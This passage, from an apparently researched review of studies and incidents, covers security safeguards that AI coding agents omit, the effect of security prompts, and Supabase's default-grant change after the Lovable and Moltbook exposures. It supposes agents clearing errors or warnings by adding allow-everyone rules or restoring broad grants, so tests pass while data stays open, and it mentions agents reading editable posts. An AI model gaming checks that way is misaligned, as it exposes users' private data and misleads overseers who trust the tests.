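Newer models have since replaced those tested in all these experiments, so the exact rates may be out of date. Konala and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and Tenzai ran its comparison in December 2025. DryRun and Amplifying tested models that were current or fairly recent in spring 2026.

Somewhat later results suggest that the pattern persisted in at least one newer generation of models. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. The newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the newest models' answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to elicit. The test covers bad code as well as missing code, so it does not give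 an omission rate. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, a university study, includes 200 applications that Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 built from neutral prompts. Scanners reported an average of about 20 findings per application for each agent. Both agents tended to leave out security headers and protective cookie settings unless told to add them. Only 103 of the 4,019 findings in the neutral group were high-severity problems in the applications' own code. Static scanners found those 103, so Amplifying's result of zero does not hold for generated code in general.

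*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a smaller pilot by the same researcher, found more serious problems with Opus 4.8. Six applications generated from neutral prompts had 51 confirmed findings, including two critical and 11 high-severity ones. Three of the applications stored passwords in plain text, whereas all 12 of Amplifying's sessions, which used older models, hashed them. Because the tasks and prompts differed, this doesn't show that the newer model was worse, only that a safeguard present in every session of one experiment can be missing in another.

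### Protections outside the application

Ong and Vikati caution that an agent may do no harm by leaving rate limiting out of an application, because many production systems put protection against password guessing in front of the application, at a gateway or a service such as Cloudflare. They conclude from their result of 0 of 12 only that neither agent added rate limiting within the application without being asked.

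The same reply applies to security headers, which a gateway can add to every response. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* ran its applications without any such additions so that every finding would reflect the generated code. A company running the same code behind a well-configured gateway could therefore be safer than the results suggest.

However, someone has to set up the gateway, and it cannot easily supply rules that depend on the application's purpose. It can slow down a thousand login attempts, but it normally lacks the information to reject an order for minus three items or to determine which of two logged-in users owns a document.

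## Experiments that add a request for the missing safeguard

Repeating a task with an added request for protection helps separate the specification failures that Farinha describes from capability failures. If the safeguard then appears, the model was able to write it. If it stays missing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to write the safeguard or the request may have been too vague.

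The measured effect of such a request varies between experiments. In one, a single extra sentence nearly doubled the share of expected safeguards in storage code. In another, a security instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs by only four percentage points.

### One sentence naming a standard

SOC 2 is an auditing standard that companies use to show customers that they protect data. Vanta, which sells compliance software, tested whether mentioning SOC 2 in a prompt changes the code a model writes. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) carried out four tasks twice each, in a fresh session every time. The neutral prompt contained no security language. The directed prompt added one sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the program was subject to SOC 2, but it named no individual safeguard.

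Before generating any of the 24 programs, Vanta wrote and froze a checklist of 12 to 15 items for each task. SOC 2 sets objectives and leaves the technical measures to each company, so the items are Vanta's interpretation. A program that satisfies all of them would not necessarily pass an audit. The table gives the share of items satisfied with the neutral prompt and then with the directed one.

| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
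|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database configuration | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| File upload with personal data | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Tool for storing files in S3 | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

Vanta reports that the sentence added 23 to 50 points. That range excludes the login service, where Fable 5 gained nothing, and Opus 5's 12-point gain on the database. The sentence helped most where the code written without it was weakest. When it was included, the storage tools turned on access logs and versioning, and the upload programs encrypted files and checked their contents, so the models could evidently write these protections.

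The test favoured the added sentence, which named SOC 2, the standard Vanta had used to write the checklist. The sentence also told the models that the data was sensitive, so the results can't show whether they responded to the standard's name or to that information.

### Safeguards that belong to the usual way of writing code

Vanta had expected models to protect applications well and infrastructure poorly, and predicted a neutral score of 40% to 60% for the database configuration. The first two models scored 77%. This task used Terraform, a tool in which developers describe databases and servers as lists of settings. The same models scored 47% on the storage task, which used a Python library that sends AWS one command at a time.

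Vanta's revised hypothesis is that models add a safeguard unprompted when it is part of how people normally write that kind of code. A Terraform database definition has named settings for encryption, backups and protection against deletion, and the models used all three without being told to. In the Python library, one command creates a bucket and another uploads the file, which completes the task. Each protection needs a separate command, and omitting it causes no error.

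The hypothesis fits Amplifying's finding that every session hashed passwords and none limited login attempts. But Vanta formed it after seeing the results of only four tasks, and says it has not tested the hypothesis. The reasoning could also be circular, because it is easy to call a safeguard "normal" once a model has included it. A fair test would need to establish beforehand how common each safeguard is in existing code.

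### What the sentence did not recover

None of the login services generated with either prompt included a hook for multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. None set the protective cookie flags or offered a way to close an account when its owner should no longer have access. Vanta concludes that a prompt has to name such items individually.

Some of the three omissions are easier to excuse than others. The cookie flags were arguably irrelevant to services that set no cookies. Multi-factor login changes what every user has to do and often needs an outside service to send codes, so a model could reasonably leave the decision to the customer, provided its output makes that clear. Omitting a way to close accounts is harder to excuse, since almost any organisation that issues accounts will eventually need to close some.

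### How Amazon's defaults change the storage score

The score of the neutral storage code depends on when someone runs it, because AWS changed two defaults in 2023. A bucket created with the first two models' code in December 2022 would have satisfied 7 of 15 items, or 47%. In February 2023, with encryption on by default, it would have satisfied 8, or 53%. From May 2023, with public access also blocked by default, it would have satisfied 9, or 60%. The 47% figure describes what the models wrote, and the 60% figure describes the state of a bucket created today.

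Counting the platform's default protections narrows the gap between the storage and database tasks from 30 points to 17, which weakens the main evidence for Vanta's hypothesis. It also reduces the benefit of the added sentence. The first two models averaged 90% on storage with the directed prompt, so their gain falls from 43 points to about 30 if the code written with that prompt already included both protections. Vanta makes this correction only for storage, but platform defaults may fill some gaps in the other tasks too.

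### A danger list that found nothing, and a scorer that erred both ways

Vanta also searched for dangerous acts, starting with four: making storage public, storing passwords without strong hashing, writing credentials into the code, and recording personal data in logs. An automatic scorer raised ten alarms in the 16 programs written by the first two models, and all ten were false.

Two weeks later, Vanta expanded its search of the same files to cover five more kinds of vulnerability, including exposed debugging tools and missing ownership checks. It found three defects in two upload programs, both written from neutral prompts. One was the program with the exposed Flask debugger and unchecked downloads. The other also had unchecked downloads, along with a page that listed every stored name and email address. Neither model repeated these defects when given the directed prompt.

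Vanta expanded the list after reading the code, so the three defects show that such faults occur but not how often. The first result of zero meant only that none of the four listed acts was present.

The automatic scorer matched patterns in the text and could not determine what value a setting would have when the program ran, so it often marked good code as failing. One configuration set the backup retention period with a variable that defaulted to 30 days, but the scorer accepted only a number written directly in the setting. Another contained a rule that blocked connections from every internet address, and the scorer misclassified it as a rule that allowed them.

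The scorer also passed a bad database configuration by Opus 5. The configuration skipped the final backup before deletion unless the environment was "production", but the environment defaulted to "dev". Anyone who accepted the defaults and later deleted the database would lose its data. The scorer missed this because it checked for the word "true" beside the setting, where the configuration had a reference to another line.

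Across 216 judgements on the first 16 programs, the scorer counted 157 items as satisfied, and a human check raised this to 169. The reviewer concentrated on items the scorer had failed, so the check was likely to find wrongful failures and miss wrongful passes, and the number of wrongful passes that remain is unknown.

### How far the Vanta results reach

Each percentage comes from one program. One item on the 14-item checklist is worth seven percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The larger gains from the added sentence are three to seven items, and these are less likely to be due to chance. All three models come from Anthropic, and Vanta never ran the code.

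The models also worked in empty folders, which may have suggested a demonstration rather than a production system. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write more secure code when nearby code already handles the relevant vulnerabilities, even if nobody tells them to follow that code. Vanta's neutral scores may therefore be too low for work in a well-secured repository, and perhaps too high for work in a badly secured one.

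An automated policy, like a gateway, can make up for what the code lacks, for example by rejecting a configuration that creates unencrypted storage. The Vanta study calls such protections compensating controls and notes that they work better for configuration than for application code. Three of the study's four defects were in application code. The fourth was the missing backup, which the scorer passed even though a policy could have blocked it.

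Vanta has a commercial interest in showing that generated code needs compliance checks. It also published a file of standing instructions for coding agents, but had not yet tested whether the file works as well as the added sentence.

### One word, or a list of requirements

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five coding assistants for the same small website with registration and login pages, varying how specific the request was. The basic prompt asked for a "clean" login system, and the second asked for a "secure and clean" one. The third added a long list of requirements, such as a minimum password length and a limit on failed logins, from guidelines by NIST, the US standards institute. In the last condition, the assistants received the list again, reported which requirements their code met, and revised the code.

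The table shows how many of the five websites had each of four protections.

| Protection | In the NIST list? | Basic | "Secure" | NIST list | After self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries that keep commands separate from data | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lockout after failed logins | Yes, as a limit on attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logout after inactivity | Yes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Header restricting which scripts a page may run | No | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

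The first row is consistent with Vanta's hypothesis, because such code now routinely includes safe database queries. In the next two rows, the list helped much more than the word "secure" did. The script header was not on the list, and three of the assistants never added it, even after checking their own work.

The assistants differed more than the average suggests. In all three rows where "secure" helped, the one website that improved came from GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt included that word, it added at least eight protections, including four security headers. Copilot running Sonnet 4.5 added none of those headers under any prompt. Singh and colleagues cite Sonnet 4.6's headers as a sign that the NIST guidance carried over to other protections, but the model had already added them in response to "secure".

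Multi-factor login was again hard to obtain. None of the websites supported it until the self-audit, after which at least two did. But the NIST list allows a password alone at its lowest level of assurance, so omitting multi-factor login was not necessarily a violation. The study also appears to have only one website for each combination of assistant and prompt, and all the prompts, including the basic one, asked for "production-ready" code. It therefore can't support its conclusion that repeated prompting is "strictly required".

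*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* tested a detailed request in its larger experiment. The directed prompt included an added paragraph that named the ten leading web security risks published by OWASP, a nonprofit, and listed specific protections such as CSRF tokens, secure cookies and security headers. Across 200 pairs of applications, this paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third, from roughly 20 per application to between 13 and 14. The reduction was similar for Claude Code and Codex. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half.

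### Requests that achieved little

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a much smaller effect. They gave five models 50 programming tasks, with and without a standing instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce production-ready code. With the instruction, the share of programs with a vulnerability fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large's share fell by 12 points, while Llama 3.3's rose by 2 points, a difference of one program.

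Integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space that holds it. A C program might reserve memory for n four-byte integers by multiplying n by 4. With 32-bit arithmetic, the largest result is 2³² − 1. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the true product is 2³² + 4, but the computer keeps only the remainder, 4. The program then reserves room for one integer and may write more than a billion. Checking that n is small enough would prevent this.

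The instruction mentioned this danger by name, yet the results for memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models learned the pattern from public C code, which mostly lacks the check. The severity of the omission depends on the platform. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so this particular value would not overflow on them. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, whose analysis engine produced the vulnerability counts, so they benefit if the problem looks serious and hard to fix by prompting.

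*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first called SecureAgentBench, found no gain from adding a reminder to choose a safer alternative if any requirement created a security risk. Its 105 tasks come from real C and C++ projects in which a human developer had once introduced a memory-safety vulnerability. One agent, SWE-agent with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, produced 16 correct and secure solutions without the reminder and 16 with it.

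The agent delivered nothing on six tasks, up from two, and 31 programs failed to compile, up from 28. Chen and colleagues explain that the reminder made the agent deliberate and test more, so it reached its time and cost limits more often. With one agent and one attempt per task, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the result shows that a request for security can use up time and money that the agent needs to finish the task.

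### Omissions or faulty constructions?

These results might be compatible if asking for safeguards helps models add missing ones but does not stop them from writing faulty code. Vanta counted mostly missing safeguards, while Blain and Noiseux, like Chen and colleagues, counted vulnerabilities.

The details do not support this explanation well. Vanta's sentence also coincided with the removal of the exposed debugging tool, which was plainly a faulty construction. The unchecked multiplication, by contrast, is better described as an omission, because the line works for ordinary values and only the check is missing. In a similar task used by Chen and colleagues, the code had to convert numbers for storage. One agent raised values that were too low but didn't cap those that were too high, so a malicious file could make the program stop.

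A more promising distinction is whether the model can add the safeguard in one recognisable place. Turning on encryption can take one setting, and adding a header to every page can take a few lines. But to prevent overflow, the model has to notice each calculation that might go wrong and work out a safe limit for it. Ownership checks are similar, since the right rule depends on the application. This distinction would also fit Tenzai's finding that agents struggled with complicated access rules despite detailed guidance. No experiment described here tests the idea directly, and the tasks differ in too many other ways for their results to settle it.

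### Naming a standard or asking for "secure" code?

The wording of the request seems to explain more, as a comparison of the studies suggests.

| Study | Added request | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanta | Calls the data sensitive and names SOC 2 | Checklist items present in the code | Gain of 0 to 50 points |
| *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* | Names OWASP and lists protections | Scanner findings | About one third fewer |
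| Singh and colleagues | The word "secure" | Protections in login websites | Small gain, except for one assistant |
| Singh and colleagues | A list of NIST requirements | Protections in login websites | Clear gain for all five assistants |
| Blain and Noiseux | Asks for best practices and overflow checks | Programs with a vulnerability | 4 points fewer |
| Chen and colleagues | Asks for safer alternatives to risky requirements | Solutions both correct and secure | No change |

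The three requests that named a standard had the clearest effects. But two of them also listed individual protections, so only Vanta's result provides much evidence about the effect of naming a standard alone. A long list also makes the task partly a test of following instructions, and it reveals much of what the researcher will look for.

There are exceptions in both directions. Blain and Noiseux's instruction named integer overflow but had no visible effect on memory allocation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that a general request led to a substantial improvement for all three agents it tested on standalone tasks.

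Newer models may make better use of a vague request. Blain and Noiseux ran this comparison on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old in 2026, and Chen and colleagues used a 2025 model. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* notes that in an earlier benchmark, BaxBench, a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others. The contrast between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 also fits this explanation, although it is based on only one website for each prompt. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give old and new models three versions of the same tasks, one with the word "secure", one with only a standard's name, and one with a list of protections.

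### Safer programs that work less often

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Vanta read the code without running it, so a safeguard that broke the program would still have earned a point. Chen and colleagues gave credit only to solutions that were secure and worked.

An experiment by Farinha shows how much this choice matters. Among the programs that worked, 86% resisted every attack when the model had received specific security requirements, compared with 65% when it had not. That looks like a large improvement. But of all 28 programs in each group, 18 were both working and secure with the requirements, and 17 without them. The percentages imply that about 21 programs worked in the first group and 26 in the second:

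18 of 21 = 86%, but 18 of 28 = 64%

17 of 26 = 65%, but 17 of 28 = 61%

The requirements made the working programs safer but reduced their number, and the two effects almost cancelled out. When an agent wrote the code, the number of programs that both worked and resisted attack fell slightly, from 16 to 15 with one framework and from 18 to 16 with another. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

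Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that a program that does nothing passes every security test. They therefore require working features as well, and test for real vulnerabilities by attacking the running program. When prompts never mentioned security, Claude Fable 5 produced code that passed both kinds of test in 25.1% of tasks. The same model satisfied 47% to 86% of Vanta's checklist items without being asked, but the two results don't conflict because they measure very different things.

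A request can also make a program larger. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that applications declared. It included requests for password hashing and secure sessions even when the application was only a page that greeted a visitor by name, so agents often added login features to applications that had no users. As a result, applications built with the paragraph had more high-severity warnings about their packages, although their own code improved. For Claude Code, the median time to build an application rose from 180 seconds to 350.

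### Asking the model to check its own work

If a model can recognise that its own code lacks a safeguard, lack of knowledge is not the main reason it left the safeguard out. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified the vulnerability in 70 of them (79%). *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) likewise reports that models can find flaws in their own code, but that asking for "secure code" helps only sometimes.

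The 79% figure probably overstates what a review would achieve in practice. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. The experiment would also need safe programs to show whether the models can distinguish them from vulnerable ones. Recognising a flaw is also easier than repairing it without breaking something else.

The self-audit by Singh and colleagues led to repairs and gave the best results of their four conditions. But it also gave the model a second attempt and another copy of the NIST list, so the benefit may not have come from the audit itself. Three of the five websites still lacked the script header, which suggests that a model auditing its work against a list may check for little that isn't on the list.

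Another approach is to identify the relevant risks before writing any code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) argues that a general request may not lead the model to use the right knowledge, and proposes adding the names of risks and protections specific to the task. The user would not have to know what to ask for, but the result would still depend on whether the analysis identified the right risks.

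Tenzai compared three strategies on the same applications it used in its neutral-prompt experiment. The first added general security instructions, the second had an agent analyse the prompt and insert security requirements before the coding began, and the third had the coding agent review its own output. Tenzai says in its abstract for AppSec Day Israel that these techniques solve "a lot (but not all)" of the problems, but it gives no separate figures for them, so readers can't tell which strategy worked best or which omissions remained.

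## Incidents with exposed databases, and a platform that changed its default

Supabase, a database hosting company, is popular for applications built with AI tools. In two prominent cases, researchers found that such applications let strangers read private data because the database lacked adequate access rules. In 2026, Supabase changed the default that had made new tables reachable from outside, so the effects of the same omission can be compared under a permissive default and a restrictive one.

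### How an application on Supabase reaches its data

A conventional web application has a server between the visitor's browser and the database, and code on that server controls which requests are allowed. Many Supabase applications have no such server. Supabase automatically provides a web interface to the database, called the Data API, and the page in the visitor's browser sends requests directly to it. Each request includes a key that identifies the project but proves nothing about the visitor. The key is public by design, and anyone who opens the page can find it.

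That leaves the database to control what each visitor may do. Supabase's *Securing your API* describes two controls. A grant gives a role (a class of user) permission to use a table. The main roles are "anon", for visitors who have not signed in, and "authenticated", for those who have. Row-level security then limits which rows a role can read or change, according to rules the developer writes.

The table shows how the two controls combine when someone tries to read a table of private notes.

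| Grant to both roles | Row-level security | Rule | A signed-in user can read | A stranger can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Any | Nothing (error) | Nothing (error) |
| Yes | Off | None | Every note | Every note |
| Yes | On | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | On | Users may read their own notes | Their own notes | Nothing |
| Yes | On | Everyone may read | Every note | Every note |

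Under the old default, Supabase gave both roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the "public" schema, the part of the database that the Data API normally serves. Row-level security was on by default only for tables created through Supabase's website. If a person or an agent created the table with a written command, it started without row-level security, so both roles could read, change and delete every note.

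The application would still have worked. When a user named Alice signs in, her browser requests her notes and displays them correctly, so a functional test that signs in as Alice passes. But the limit to Alice's notes is set in the browser's request, and the database would also answer a request without that limit.

A half-finished protection is easier to notice than a missing one. If a developer turns on row-level security but writes no rule, Alice sees an empty list instead of her notes. An agent that keeps editing until the notes appear could write the correct rule, but turning the protection off again or writing a rule that lets everyone read the notes would also make them appear.

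### The exposed Lovable projects

Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's rival Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that anyone could read the site's table of users, which held the email addresses of about 500 people.

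Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. By the next day, it had found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 projects, 10.3% of those checked. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services such as Google Maps.

The script may have missed some exposures because it checked only homepages and never signed in. It may also have counted some tables that their owners meant to be public, since Palmer does not explain how it told these apart from accidental exposures. Missing table rules can't account for every case. Three of the six example addresses Palmer lists lead to functions, which run code and return a result, and row-level security does not apply to functions.

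Palmer reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable only confirmed receipt. On 14 April, another engineer publicly described the same weakness, with examples that included people's debts and home addresses. Palmer's side then gave Lovable and Supabase 45 days' notice and published on 29 May. The public CVE catalogue lists the vulnerability as CVE-2025-48757.

Shortly before publication, Palmer checked Linkable again. The site now seemed to restrict signed-in users, but visitors who had not signed in could still read everything and add records, including one that marked an account as paid.

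### A scanner that may have checked only for existence

Lovable had released a security scan on 24 April, while the notice period was running. According to Palmer, it "merely checks for the existence of any RLS policy" and not whether the policy is correct. (RLS is row-level security, and a policy is one of its rules.)

The published evidence for this claim is thin. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), a technical advisory, makes the more cautious claim that Lovable's publishing step warns about tables without row-level security but doesn't necessarily show whether the rules are sufficient. Neither document includes the scan's output for a table with a faulty rule. Linkable, a site maintained by a Lovable employee, was still exposed a month after the scan's release. That fits the claim, but Palmer does not report whether anyone had scanned the site. The claim also comes from a competitor's employee,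 so it seems plausible but unconfirmed.

A check that only confirms row-level security exists would miss rules that allow too much access. Naryzhnykh (2026), a developer who takes over AI-built applications, gives an example in *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder*. It is a small task tracker whose handwritten rules copy those that Lovable and a similar service, Bolt, generate. Row-level security is on for all five tables, so the application would pass the check. But the rules for profiles, projects and project members let everyone read every row, and another rule lets any signed-in user add a member to any project. Naryzhnykh built the example to illustrate a pattern, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

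Rules that give everyone access are errors of commission, and a scanner that checks only whether a rule exists could encourage them. If an agent responds to a warning about a missing rule by adding one that gives everyone access, the warning disappears but the data stays exposed.

Supabase's own tools check more than whether rules exist. In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) lists a scanner that also looks for rules that could be stricter and for exposed sensitive columns. In April, it added a preview feature that runs a read request as a chosen role and shows which rules apply. This tests the effective state directly, at least for reading.

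### Platform or customer?

GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the official record, rates the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 and marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The "disputed" label means that the supplier objects, not that anyone has upheld the objection. In its January review, Supabase similarly takes responsibility for the platform and leaves the security of each application to the customer.

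A reasonable argument for this position is that only the customer knows who should see a table. For example, a shop's list of products should be public but its list of buyers should not, and a platform can't always tell the two apart.

However, this argument for letting the customer decide does not settle what the default should be. A platform could just as well keep every table closed until the customer opens it. Palmer warned in a formal notice that generated projects might lack adequate rules unless the user asked for them, and suspected that many users did not fully understand row-level security. A customer can accept responsibility for a setting in a contract without knowing that the setting exists, and the people whose phone numbers are in the table have usually not agreed to anything.

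Palmer mostly criticizes Lovable, whose tool produced the applications. But Supabase chose the default that made an unprotected table reachable. Either company could have prevented many of the exposures, Lovable by generating sound rules and Supabase by refusing access to tables without a grant. Customers could protect only their own projects, and only after learning what to look for.

### Moltbook

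Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had built it: "I didn't write a single line of code". The cloud security company Wiz found the site's Supabase database open on 31 January and described the finding in *Hacking Moltbook*. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

The public key was in the page's code, as Supabase intends. Row-level security was missing, so the key gave anyone access to about 4.75 million records. These included 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million tokens that would let a stranger take over an agent's account, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. Strangers could also edit posts, which other AI agents would then read and might act on.

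Moltbook's team responded quickly, but needed four rounds of fixes.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures three tables |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures four more, including private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz discovers three more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
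| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

Wiz traces the exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting", but the timeline suggests a more complicated cause. Row-level security is set separately for each table, and its rules can treat reading and writing differently. The default was permissive, so any table the team overlooked stayed open.

Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from publicity about such faults, but its account is specific and Moltbook's team acted on it. The account is good evidence that an application can attract many users and appear to work while its database is open to anyone. It is weaker evidence about the AI tool's part, because it does not include the founder's prompts or the tool's replies. The tool may have left out the rules without comment, or it may have given a warning that the founder ignored.

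Wiz's account also doesn't show how common this fault is among AI-built applications, because researchers write about the databases they find open. Palmer's scan does give a rate, but only for one company's showcase in March 2025.

### One table under two defaults

Supabase announced its new default on 28 April 2026. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) explains that the Data API will no longer reach new tables in the public schema unless someone adds a grant. Suppose an agent creates a table with this command:

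```sql
create table public.notes (id bigint, owner uuid, body text);
```

The command sets up three columns: a number for each note, the account that owns it, and its text. It contains no grant and does not turn on row-level security.

Under the old default, Supabase fills the first gap by granting both roles access. The application can immediately read and save notes, but so can a stranger, and no error message appears to show that anything is missing.

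Under the new default, the command still creates the table, but the application's first request for a note fails, and so does the stranger's request. The application receives error 42501, "permission denied for table notes", with a hint that contains the exact command to grant the missing permission.

The agent wrote the same line both times, and only the platform's default changed. As with the firewall rule for remote login, the missing grant now breaks the feature, so an ordinary functional test will find it. Supabase says an agent can use the hint to correct itself.

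Supabase gives AI agents as a main reason for the change. It says that when it launched, a person reviewed each change to a database's structure and turned on row-level security for new tables. Now agents, scripts and AI platforms create tables too, often without human review. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create about 60% of new databases on the platform. Harold Giménez, a Supabase vice president, told the interviewers that the company wants agents to work without human intervention, which raises the question of how to secure what no human looks at.

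The reason accounts more for when Supabase changed the default than for the flaw itself. Supabase acknowledges that the old grants also exposed tables that a developer had forgotten to protect. Its earlier improvements, such as warning labels and email alerts, helped only if someone read them. The safer default for tables created through the website did not cover tables created by command. The new default applies to any new table in the public schema, however it is created.

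The change will break old scripts that create tables without grants. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), a trade report, predicts trouble from setup scripts and templates that people wrote years ago, but still favors a visible failure over silent exposure. One project owner who received Supabase's email warning about the change was unsure whether it affected their project.

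### Whether the change took effect

Supabase planned three steps. From 28 April, people could choose the new behaviour when creating a project. On 30 May, it would become the default for new projects, and on 30 October Supabase would apply it to new tables in all existing projects. In a revised notice, Supabase (2026) changed the May step to a gradual rollout over a few weeks so that it could monitor the effects.

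The May step seems to have happened. On 10 June, a change to Supabase's command-line tool switched the tool's own default to match "the new cloud default" (Coveralls, 2026).

It is unclear whether the October step took effect on schedule. Firerun reported on 20 October that it was still due on 30 October, and Supabase's changelog listed the same date. But Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, which runs to 13 November, has no entry confirming or postponing it. As of 11 November, Supabase's security guide still described the old grants as the default for existing projects and said that the company "is changing" it, though the guide may have been out of date. The owner of an older project can check by running a query from the guide that lists the permissions new tables will receive.

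Supabase does not appear to have published any measurement of the effect. This is a missed opportunity, because the gradual rollout resembles a natural experiment. Projects that started in the same week could have had different defaults, so Supabase could compare how many of their tables ended up reachable without row-level security. A comparison over a longer period would be less reliable, because the company also turned off a second automatic interface by default in May and offered new instructions for coding agents.

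By design, the new default blocks access to a table without a grant, but how people and agents respond to the error needs to be measured. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 new tables lack row-level security, and their applications need 800 of them through the Data API. The other 200 stay closed because nobody has a reason to add a grant. If half of the 800 receive a grant but no row-level security, 400 tables end up open, compared with 1,000 under the old default. If all 800 do, the reduction is only 20%. The benefit could therefore be large or small, depending on what the agent does after reading the hint.

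### What a grant leaves unprotected

Supabase's notice advises developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules as a unit, but the error and its hint cover only the grant. An agent that copies the hint will make the feature work but leave the table without row-level security, as it would have been before the default changed. A functional test can find the missing grant, but it is no better than before at finding the missing rule.

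Following the hint exactly would still limit the damage, because it gives one role one permission, such as letting visitors read, whereas the old default also let them add, change and delete rows. But broader fixes are easy to find. Supabase's *Database API 42501 errors*, the help page for this error, offers one command that grants a single permission and another that grants all four. For projects that break after adopting the new default, the notice supplies commands that restore the old grants on every table in the schema at once. Anyone who uses them then has to remove access from each table that should be private. An agent trying to clear the error could grant all four permissions or restore the old grants, and the result would pass the same tests as a careful grant.

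Existing tables keep their grants, so a table that was open before the change stays open until its owner restricts access. The change also doesn't affect rules that let everyone read. Naryzhnykh's task tracker would be as exposed as before once its tables had the grants it needs to work.

Functions can also be exposed by default, because PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, lets every role run a new function unless someone removes that permission. According to Supabase's guide, turning off automatic access to new tables does not change this. A function that returns a secret key, like one in Palmer's list, could therefore remain open to strangers even if every table in the project has correct grants and rules.

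## Scans of deployed applications built with AI tools

Linkable and Moltbook were single cases. To estimate how common such exposures are, researchers examine many live applications. Rates based on their figures range from 0.5% to 98%, largely because they counted different faults in different groups of applications.

### An audit that included the source code

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined both source code and live sites. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code or Lovable leaves in a project, such as a settings folder named after the agent, and found 74,800 candidates. They dropped tutorials and projects that were very small or had almost no documentation. They kept the rest only if an AI system had started the project and written more than 85% of both its code and its commits (saved sets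 of changes).

That left 10,517 applications, of which 9,935 were web applications. Of those, 1,170 had a working public address. Deng and colleagues drew 200 of these at random, so their results should hold for that group to within about four percentage points. The results are harder to extend to people who build an application on a platform and never publish its code. When a commit had no label naming an AI tool, the researchers inferred whether AI had written it from its style, such as emoji and bulleted lists, which people use too.

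AI agents audited each application four times and produced 9,353 reports. Merging duplicates and discarding weak reports left 1,934. Another agent traced the code and tried harmless requests on the live sites, which cut the number to 1,513. Two of the researchers reviewed each remaining report and accepted it only if both thought an attacker could exploit the flaw. They accepted 1,471. The true number of flaws could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the agents had reported, and an agent can overlook a missing check.

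Of the 200 applications, 180 (90%) had at least one vulnerability. In 75.5% of them, someone could reach data or functions they should not have had access to. A revised version of the paper has a smaller collection of 9,041 applications, with 200 drawn from 984 deployed ones, and reports that 91% had a vulnerability.

The November 2026 survey by Jha and colleagues mentions an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found vulnerabilities in more than 90%. That audit is the same study, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

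### How many of the faults were missing checks

Deng and colleagues sorted the 1,471 vulnerabilities into eight "failure modes".

| Failure mode | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | A page displays text from another service without cleaning it | 646 | 43.9% |
| Design for a demonstration | Secret tokens "encrypted" in a way anyone can reverse | 237 | 16.1% |
| Side effects of a fix | A password written into the code because the real login failed | 213 | 14.5% |
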